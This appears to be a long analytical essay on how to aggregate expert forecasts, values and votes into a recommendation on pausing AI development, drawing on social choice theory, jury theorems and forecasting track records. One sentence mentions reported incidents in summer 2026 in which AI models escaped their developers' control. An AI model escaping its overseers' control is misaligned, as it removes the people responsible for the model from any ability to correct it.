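Participants in the adversarial collaboration had read the same material and discussed it for weeks, which favours geometric pooling. But their disagreement seems to be between two views of how the world works, one of which may simply be wrong, and that favours linear pooling. In a mass survey, by contrast, some respondents know things from inside AI companies that others don't, and many probably spent only a minute or two on the question. Geometric pooling is a poor choice for such a survey because a careless answer of zero has so much effect on the result.

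The median suits a large survey better, since a few extreme or careless answers barely affect it. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of experts, it also has the main advantages of both other methods. It depends only on the experts' probabilities for the event in question. Updating on agreed evidence also leaves the experts in the same order, so taking the median before or after the update gives the same result. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which require more than two outcomes.

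When experts assign probabilities to several outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers about five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probabilities were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. They add up to 75%, although the five options cover everything that could happen.

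The median is also unstable when a group divides evenly. Suppose 11 people say 20% and 11 say 0.12%. Adding one more sceptic makes the median 0.12%, while adding one more concerned expert instead makes it 20%. With 22 people, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle answers, which again requires choosing between 10.1% and 1.7%.

Some evidence suggests that medians are accurate. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On these, the median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the median did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends, and these were short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen.

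### No track record on extinction

It would help to know whose forecasts deserve more weight. On AI progress, the superforecasters did worse than the domain experts. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%.

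This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but not a strong one. Four closely related questions are a small sample, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

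Waiting wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose you think the estimates of 20% and 0.12% are equally likely to be right, and humanity survives to 2100. The sceptic gave this outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned expert 80%. By Bayes' rule, your confidence in the sceptic should rise from 50% to only about 56%. Survival would be even weaker evidence for choosing between the methods of averaging, because their results, 1.7% and 10.1%, both imply that survival is very likely. Only extinction would be strong evidence, favouring the concerned expert by 167 to 1.

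*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that experts' estimates of catastrophe differ from almost every other forecast that policymakers see, because they "are not the result of a validated model or method". This seems right, and no method of averaging can fix the problem. But the criticism applies to an estimate of 0.12% as much as to one of 20%, so it doesn't support citing the low estimates as a reason to continue AI development.

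The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with the human experts' 5%. The institute notes that a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. But doing well on a benchmark does not prove that a model, or a person, is good at predicting extinction. The models also disagreed with one another, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, so their forecasts need averaging too.

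Another response is to stop asking for a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts to rate separately the evidence that a risk will occur and the evidence that it won't. The answers set a lower and an upper limit on the risk. If an expert rates the evidence for a catastrophe at 5% and the evidence against it at 60%, the risk lies between 5% and 40%, and the 35-point gap reflects ignorance. This distinguishes an expert who has good evidence for 20% from one who says 20% for lack of a better idea. But if the expert would support a pause only when the risk is above 10%, the range doesn't show whether to pause.

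## Combining experts' reasons, beliefs and values

A person's verdict on whether AI development should pause depends on their estimate of the risk, whether they think a pause would work, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing AI's benefits. A panel could count its members' verdicts, or it could combine their answers on each of these questions and work out a verdict from the results. The two methods can give opposite verdicts even when every expert reasons correctly.

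### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose three experts each consider two premises: that developers will probably build AI systems within ten years that can escape human control, and that a pause would lower the risk. All three would favour a pause if and only if both premises were true.

| Expert | Dangerous systems within ten years? | Would a pause lower the risk? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
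| Advocate | yes | yes | yes |
| Fatalist | yes | no | no |
| Doubter | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The experts accept each premise by two to one but reject "pause" by two to one. The majority's three answers contradict one another, although no individual expert's answers do.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Most of the judges may accept each point even though only one judge accepts both and finds the defendant liable.

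The contradiction can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Similarly, a standing panel on AI might publish a finding about dangerous systems one year and a finding about the effects of a pause the next, and so commit itself to a recommendation that most of its members reject.

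List and Pettit proved that a different voting rule would not solve the problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. It assumes that each person's judgments are complete (for each statement, they accept either it or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No procedure that satisfies universal domain, anonymity, and systematicity can guarantee that the group's judgments will have these same qualities. The first two conditions are familiar from May's theorem. Systematicity means that the group's judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

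The three experts in the example show why. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to accept both or reject both of any two statements with equally many supporters. Two experts accept that dangerous systems are coming, two accept that a pause would lower the risk, and two deny that both are true. If the group accepts all three of these claims, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that the first two are both true, which contradicts its rejection of each. A similar example exists for any larger odd number of experts. With an even number, a tied vote on a single statement is enough, because the group must then either accept both the statement and its negation or reject both.

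The theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns connected judgments instead of rankings. As with Arrow's, a group can avoid the problem by dropping one of the theorem's conditions. If it drops completeness, it can choose to accept only statements with very large majorities. List and Pettit report that with *k* statements to vote on, majorities of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* cannot contradict one another. Two premises and a recommendation make three statements, so each would need more than two-thirds of the votes. No statement in the example reaches that threshold, so development continues by default.

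Ordinary majority voting also gives consistent judgments if the experts can be arranged in a row so that, for every statement, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of experts, the majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. If the doubter rejected both premises, the row would be advocate, fatalist, doubter, and the group would hold the fatalist's views, which are consistent. Discussion might bring experts' views into this pattern, but it is not guaranteed to.

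### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

A group can also give up systematicity. Under a premise-based procedure, the panel votes on each premise and derives its recommendation from the results, so the three experts recommend a pause. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the experts reason privately and vote only on the recommendation, so they recommend continuing.

Voting on premises gives the public reasons it can check. If new evidence showed that a pause would not lower the risk, everyone could see that the recommendation should change. A bare vote for or against a pause reveals much less. For instance, the 70% who opposed a halt in the AAAI survey may include both people like the doubter and people like the fatalist, who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

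But someone has to choose the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which statements should count as premises and which as conclusions. Voting on the conclusion lets experts weigh considerations that the organisers left out, such as freedom of research. It also removes an incentive to misreport. Under the premise-based procedure, the fatalist, who opposes a pause, could prevent one by falsely denying that dangerous systems are coming. The panel would then tell the government that there is less danger than most panel members believe.

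The premise-based procedure can even overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose a pause also requires a third premise, that governments could enforce it. If each of three experts rejects a different premise, each premise passes by two to one, and the panel recommends a pause that all its members oppose. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) examines how far such conflicts can be avoided. When all three premises are necessary, as here, requiring more than two-thirds support for each prevents the conflict.

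With other decision rules, it is harder to stop a panel from overturning its members' unanimous conclusion. A government might promise to pause if at least two of four warning signs appear. Suppose three experts all see the first sign, and each also sees one other sign that nobody else sees. All three think the condition for a pause is met, but only the first sign gets a majority, so the panel finds one sign and recommends continuing. Nehring proves that when there are four or more criteria, and meeting more than one but not all of them is enough, any method that combines the votes on each criterion separately can overturn a unanimous conclusion, unless it makes one person a dictator.

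Dividing the work by specialism doesn't help either. A panel might let AI researchers decide whether dangerous systems are coming and let diplomats decide whether a pause would work. If the researchers expect such systems but think a pause would fail, and the diplomats think a pause would work but don't expect such systems, the panel will recommend a pause that none of its members wants.

Nehring argues that whether this is a reason to reject premise-based voting depends on the group's relation to the decision. If its members are deciding about their own interests, overruling all of them is hard to defend. If they share responsibility for a decision on behalf of others, as judges do, the reasons matter more and their unanimity less. An expert panel on AI is mostly in the second position, because a catastrophe would harm everybody else as well as its members, and the members' agreement cannot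 replace other people's consent. This favours voting on premises, if the panel can agree on what the premises are.

### How much risk justifies a pause

A yes-or-no premise such as "dangerous systems are coming" leaves out how likely a catastrophe is and how much is at stake. A simple model includes both. Let *p* be an expert's probability of catastrophe if development continues, *b* the benefit of safe development, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. Pausing has a value of zero. Continuing brings the benefit with probability 1 − *p* and the loss with probability *p*, so the expert should prefer to continue if

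(1 − p)b > pL.

Adding *pb* to both sides gives *b* > *p*(*b* + *L*), so the expert should continue only if

p < b/(b + L).

The right-hand side is the pause threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the loss to the benefit. If they are equally large, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 5%, and if it is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%.

Two experts can therefore agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about pausing. One who thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as safe AI would be good has a threshold of 20% and wants to continue. Another who thinks it would be 49 times as bad has a threshold of 2% and wants to pause. More research on the probability of catastrophe might never resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on that probability. They may disagree about whether to count the people who would have lived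 in future centuries, or about how much better AI could make life.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how much can depend on the second of these questions. They model a benevolent planner who decides whether to develop AI that could do all economically valuable work. Under realistic assumptions about risk aversion, the planner may prefer not to develop it if the risk of extinction cannot be eliminated. This can change only if there is no upper limit to how good life can become, because the gain from extreme abundance may then outweigh the loss of humanity's future.

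The simple model treats a pause as giving up both the benefits and the risks for good. Most proposals are for a temporary pause, after which development resumes. If a pause lowers the risk from *p* to *q* and the delay reduces the benefit by *c*, pausing is better when

(p − q)(b + L) > (1 − q)c.

In the simple model, an expert with *b* = 1 and *L* = 19 has a threshold of 5%. If she puts the risk at 4%, she should prefer continuing to giving up AI altogether. But she should favour a pause if it would lower the risk to 3% and lose only a twentieth of the benefit, since the left-hand side is 0.2 and the right-hand side is about 0.05. The fatalist, who thinks a pause would leave the risk unchanged, should oppose it even if the risk is 40%, since the left-hand side is zero.

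### A survey of risk and tolerance

Surveys that ask people to estimate risks usually don't ask how much risk they would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it from April to July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The team invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 completed the questionnaire. Most respondents (87%) were current or former US government staff.

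Respondents chose a range for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also chose a range for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set this limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% said they were too uncertain to set one. In the simple model, a limit below 1% implies that a catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as the benefits would be good, and a limit of 20% or higher implies at most four times as bad.

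Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 34 (61%) put the risk at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presents this headline result as the view of a majority of national security experts, but those 34 people are only 31% of the full sample.

Even among those 56, it isn't clear that most think the risk is too high. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 25 people (45%) chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and nine (16%) chose the same range for both. Somebody who answers "1% to 5%" twice may believe the risk is 2% and accept 4%, or the reverse. A majority of the 56 is 29, so at least four of those nine would have to think the risk exceeds their limit.

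When the survey asked directly about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% chose "balanced". These answers are less cautious than the comparison of risks with limits would suggest. The two results cover different sets of people, and leaning towards safety is not the same as wanting a pause. But some respondents may also think like the fatalist, finding the risk unacceptable but doubting that slowing down in the United States would reduce it. Respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the proposed ways to reduce catastrophic risks, which fits this explanation.

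The sample was not random, and people who already worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Tkeshelashvili also said that the survey closed before the summer's incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' control, and that these incidents would have influenced the answers. The survey is most useful as a model for other surveys, which could ask for exact numbers instead of ranges and add a question about how much a pause would lower the risk.

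### Agreeing for opposite reasons

If experts give both their risk estimates and their values, a panel could average each separately and then calculate what the group should do. The result can also contradict a unanimous verdict. Suppose two experts both set the benefit of safe development at 1.

| | Risk (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 50 | 0.99 − (0.01 × 50) = +0.49 |
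| Expert B | 40% | 1 | 0.60 − (0.40 × 1) = +0.20 |
| Average beliefs and values | 20.5% | 25.5 | 0.795 − (0.205 × 25.5) = about −4.4 |

Both experts want to continue, since each gives continuing a positive value. A thinks a catastrophe would be terrible but is very unlikely. B thinks a catastrophe is quite likely, but that its harm would be no greater than the benefit of safe AI. The group's risk estimate of 20.5% exceeds its threshold of 3.8%, so the group pauses even though both experts want to continue.

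Averaging beliefs and values separately gives the same result as averaging the verdicts of four people: A, B, and two imaginary experts, one with A's beliefs and B's values and the other with B's beliefs and A's values. The imaginary expert with B's 40% risk and A's loss of 50 would value continuing at −19.4, which is negative enough to outweigh the other three verdicts, even though nobody on the panel holds this combination of views.

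The result also depends on how the panel compares one person's values with another's. Setting *b* at 1 for both experts lets A's loss of 50 dominate the average. The panel could instead rescale each expert's values so that the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a result by Brandl that supports rescaling of this kind. Rescaling amounts to averaging the experts' thresholds, which are about 2% for A and 50% for B. The average threshold of 26% is higher than the average risk estimate of 20.5%, so the group now continues. The panel therefore has to justify its scale before it can use the −4.4 as a reason to pause.

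### Two impossibility theorems

Choosing a better scale would fix this example but not the general problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They required that if everyone holds the same belief, the group holds it too, and that the group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member, whatever the others think.

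The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. He assumed that the experts and the group all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, which imply that a person acts as if they had definite probabilities and maximised expected value. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) summarises what follows if the experts' beliefs and values differ enough. If the group must share every strict preference that all the experts share, either its probabilities or its values must be those of a single expert. If it must also be indifferent whenever all the experts are, and prefer any option that at least one expert prefers and nobody opposes, no group preference meets all the requirements.

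A weighted average leaves out both imaginary experts only if one real expert has all the weight on both beliefs and values. Otherwise, there will be some decision on which an imaginary expert's view outweighs the agreement of the real ones.

A panel could avoid this by averaging only the experts' final values for continuing. In the example, +0.49 and +0.20 average about +0.35, so the group continues, as both experts want. But the group no longer has stable values. With the average risk of 20.5%, a final value of +0.35 implies a loss of about 2.2. If A came to share B's risk estimate of 40%, the implied loss would rise to 25.5. The group would seem to have decided that a catastrophe was more than ten times worse, although A had changed only a forecast.

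In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin explores another way to avoid the paradox, which is to let the value of an outcome depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. If this dependence is unrestricted, the paradox disappears, but the experts' preferences no longer reveal their probabilities. The approach would therefore be of little use to a government that consulted the panel to learn how large the risk is.

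### What unanimity is worth

Mongin's main reply is that the group has no duty to follow a unanimous preference like the one in the example. He calls it spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, and the rest because they are sure it won't. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

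A and B's shared wish to continue therefore does not settle the matter for an expert panel. But Mongin is clear that spurious unanimity does not support the opposite choice either, so someone who wants to recommend a pause in this case still has to defend the averages.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, defend combining people's probabilities and values separately. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's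 probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of its members' values.

This makes separate averaging consistent, and with equal weights and *b* = 1 it leads to a pause. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the values keep equal weight, the group would continue only if A's forecast had at least about 93% of the weight on beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues also report that Howard Raiffa discussed a panel of this kind in 1968. All of its experts preferred one option, but another was better according to their average beliefs and values, and Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

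The duel is an imperfect analogy for AI, because the gentlemen are betting against each other. They can't both be right that they will probably win, whereas A and B would both benefit from safe AI and both suffer from a catastrophe. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates the two cases. Unanimity counts if everyone could share a belief that would lead them all to the same preference. No such belief exists for the duel, but one does for A and B, since they would both still want to continue if they both put the risk at 1%. On this test, their agreement counts in favour of continuing.

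The test probably should not decide the matter here. B believes the risk is 40%, not 1%, and if B is right, A would be horrified by the decision to continue. Their agreement would probably end if B persuaded A about the size of the risk.

The group still pauses if it averages beliefs geometrically instead of linearly. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, given some minimal conditions, a group that follows expected value and updates consistently on new evidence must average values linearly and beliefs geometrically. For A and B, averaging beliefs geometrically lowers the group's risk estimate from 20.5% to about 7.6%. With an average loss of 25.5, continuing is then worth about −1.0, which is still worse than pausing.

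Letting experts give ranges instead of single probabilities doesn't help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends this kind of result to people whose beliefs are sets of probabilities, and weighted averages are central there too. If A's range were 0.5% to 2% and B's were 20% to 60%, equal weights would give averages from about 10% to 31%, all above the group's threshold of 3.8%.

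Agreement about probabilities can be misleading, as Mongin shows with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each is then asked whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even. A person who drew a white ball will assume that the other probably drew a black one, and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two and the right answer is "even". *Bayesian social aggregation* raises a related objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, which can force the group to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. Experts from rival AI companies, each with confidential test results, could be in this position and would need to share what they know before anyone relied on their agreement.

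If a panel's members supply only forecasts and the government supplies the values, averaging need not conflict with unanimity. With a single threshold, linear pooling can't overturn a unanimous verdict, because if every expert's estimate is on the same side of the threshold, their average is too. At the panel's average of 20.5%, a government that shared B's values would continue, because its threshold would be 50%, while one that shared A's values would pause, because its threshold would be about 2%. Whether experts' values should count at all is a separate question.

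## When a majority of experts is likely to be right

Suppose a government decides which outcomes count as better and asks experts only whether pausing would turn out better than continuing. That question has a right answer, even if nobody ever learns it. Each vote is then evidence about what that answer is, and a good voting rule usually produces the right answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to voters choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above 50%, and that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd numbers of voters), and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group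 grows.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Over many tosses, the share of heads settles near 60%, so heads will very likely be the majority.

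By the same reasoning, if each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

If the theorem's assumptions held for AI researchers, surveying a few thousand of them would practically settle whether to pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* suggests that when a theorem implies huge crowds are infallible, we might treat that as an argument against its assumptions.

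### Experts who share their sources

Even when researchers answer a survey in private, their answers may not be independent. Many had similar training, read the same papers and news, and work for the same few employers, whose interests may also push their answers in one direction. A misleading result that is widely read can lead many of them to make the same mistake.

Suppose the answers of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. The share of correct votes among *n* experts then has 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if they were independent. In this respect, they are worth only

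m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 experts are worth 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10, and a million are also worth about 10. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 1,000 independent experts is almost certain to be right, but a majority of 1,000 correlated ones is right only about three times in four.

Suppose the evidence that all the experts share points to the right answer 75% of the time and is misleading the other 25%. Each expert independently has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is good and a 30% chance when it is misleading, so an individual expert is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 experts will almost certainly be right when the evidence is good and wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time. Adding more experts can't raise its accuracy above 75%.

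More evidence could make a majority more likely to be right. Ten laboratories that test AI systems by different methods add more information than ten more readers of the same test report, who mostly add interpretations. Discussion makes experts' sources more alike, but it also lets each expert draw on more sources, which should usually improve their judgment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. However, a mistaken but persuasive expert may convince the rest.

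### How experts' AI forecasts have fared

The theorem also assumes that voters are right more often than not. Skill at building AI doesn't guarantee this, since whether a pause would turn out better than continuing depends on politics and economics as well as technology. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

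People can do considerably better than chance on technical questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), participants given background evidence on AI-related research advances answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A majority of independent voters with that success rate would be very reliable, but these questions were about research results, not policy.

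The longest record comes from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, who estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible by February 2023, compared with about nine that the researchers had expected. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities they gave and what happened, was 0.21. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

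Levermore says the researchers did a fairly good job, with a score of 0.21. But giving every task a 31% chance, the share that were achieved, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in 2016. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd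 compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, superforecasters and the public even less, and company leaders slightly too much.

Experts may not always beat other forecasters. They did on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest on AI benchmarks for 2023 in which experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did. In both cases, both groups erred in the same direction, so a larger crowd would not have corrected the mistake.

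Experts can also share the opposite error and expect too much progress. The tournament's domain experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual figure at 0.01 million. Some people have expected too much of AI, too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.

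Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been less reliable than forecasts of test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most of whom had some background in AI. Their median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. The group was unusual, since it was recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, and three-quarters of its members put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%.

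Voting on a pause is harder still, because experts must compare what happens if development pauses with what happens if it doesn't. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to this comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that earlier models did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" People might do worse on such questions too, and nobody will be able to score their comparisons because only one of the two outcomes will happen.

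This record doesn't show that AI experts would be wrong about a pause more often than right. In the tournament, members of the educated public did far worse than either specialists or superforecasters, so knowledge helps. But a success rate of 60% on this question is a guess. We also can't infer from the tendency to underestimate progress which way to correct the vote, because researchers who expected slow progress may equally have underestimated the dangers or the benefits of continuing.

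### When one mistake costs more than the other

Simple majority rule treats wrongly pausing and wrongly continuing as equally bad. If one is worse, requiring a different share of the vote gives better results, even without any argument from fairness or consent for a higher threshold.

Suppose *k* of *n* independent experts say that pausing would turn out better, and each has the same probability *c* of being right, whichever answer is true. If pausing really is better, *k* experts are right and *n* − *k* are wrong, and the probability of that pattern of votes is cᵏ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If continuing is better, the probability is (1 − c)ᵏcⁿ⁻ᵏ. Dividing the former by the latter gives

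(c/(1 − c))^(2k − n).

If the government thought both answers equally likely before the vote, these are its odds afterwards that pausing is better. Let *R* be the cost of wrongly continuing divided by the cost of wrongly pausing. The government should pause if the odds multiplied by *R* exceed 1 or, taking logarithms, if

(2k − n) ln(c/(1 − c)) + ln R > 0.

If 101 experts are each right 60% of the time, and wrongly continuing is 100 times as bad as wrongly pausing, the condition for a pause is 0.405(2*k* − 101) + 4.605 > 0, where *k* is the number of votes to pause. So *k* must exceed 44.8, and 45 votes are enough. If wrongly pausing is 100 times as bad as wrongly continuing, a pause needs 57 votes. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it needs 51.

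If wrongly continuing is a hundred times as harmful as wrongly pausing, the quota moves by only six votes, because each expert who changes sides multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. With 45 votes for a pause, the government should be about 99% sure that continuing would turn out better, but it still pauses because continuing would do so much more harm if that judgment were wrong.

This quota also removes a reason for experts to vote against what they believe. Suppose every expert agrees that wrongly continuing is 100 times as bad as wrongly pausing, but a simple majority decides. A vote then matters only if the other 100 experts are split evenly. In that case, an expert who thinks continuing is better should still vote to pause, because her own judgment isn't reliable enough to outweigh the difference in harm. If everyone reasoned this way, we could learn nothing from the votes about what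 the experts believe. With a quota of 45, her vote matters when 44 of the others favour a pause and 56 don't, and she then does best to vote for what she believes.

But the experts must leave it to the government to weigh the harms. An expert who votes to pause because even a 5% risk is too high has already weighed them, so lowering the quota would count them twice.

The formula assumes that if pausing is better, 60% of experts will tend to say so. This assumption would probably fail if experts ignored how bad each outcome would be. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% should then say that continuing will probably turn out better. Most experts give low estimates, so most would probably vote to continue even if a catastrophe were coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of incredible truths, in which voters tend to miss a truth that seemed unlikely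 beforehand.

Suppose instead that each expert has a 20% chance of voting to pause if pausing is better and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each vote to pause then doubles the odds that pausing is better, while each vote to continue lowers them by only a ninth. If wrongly pausing and wrongly continuing are equally bad and the government starts with even odds, 15 votes to pause out of 101 are enough to justify a pause. If the government starts by giving pausing only a 5% chance of being better, it needs 19.

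All these quotas assume that the experts err independently. In the model where shared evidence misleads everyone a quarter of the time, a unanimous vote can move even odds to three to one at most. The vote can therefore change the decision only if neither mistake is more than three times as bad as the other. If wrongly continuing is 100 times as bad as wrongly pausing, for example, the government should pause even when all 101 experts say that continuing is better. The reverse holds if wrongly pausing is 100 times as bad.

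### Giving better experts more weight

When experts differ in competence, the same formula should use each expert's own *c*. Each vote to pause adds ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) to the total, and each vote to continue subtracts it. An expert who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41 and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, so the better expert outweighs five of the others but not six. An expert who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because their vote to pause is evidence for continuing.

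Ignoring differences in experts' accuracy can make a larger panel less accurate. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time.

No expert has a track record on pausing AI, so it is difficult to find out who is right about it 90% of the time. If a panel weights votes by accuracy and overrates one member, that person gets the influence of several. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that even where track records exist, it is surprisingly hard for weighted methods to beat a simple majority consistently.

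### Surprisingly popular answers

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method that doesn't require respondents' track records. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted.

Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share, so a method that chooses the answer that is more popular than predicted would choose "no".

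Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know both figures, but not which case is real, will predict a share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 60%. Because this is lower than predicted, the method selects "no", the right answer. Prelec and colleagues proved that if people reason in this ideal way, the method always selects the best answer that the available evidence supports. They also showed that no method can guarantee this from votes and confidence levels alone.

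Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for one set of general-knowledge questions.

The results on art prices are the most relevant to AI. When a work was worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising it as expensive, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The new method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

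A vote on pausing AI could have the same bias, since every expert knows that global catastrophes are rare. If 30% of experts said that pausing would turn out better, but on average they had predicted that only 15% would say so, the method would choose pausing. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to rankings, so a panel could also use it to compare several pause policies.

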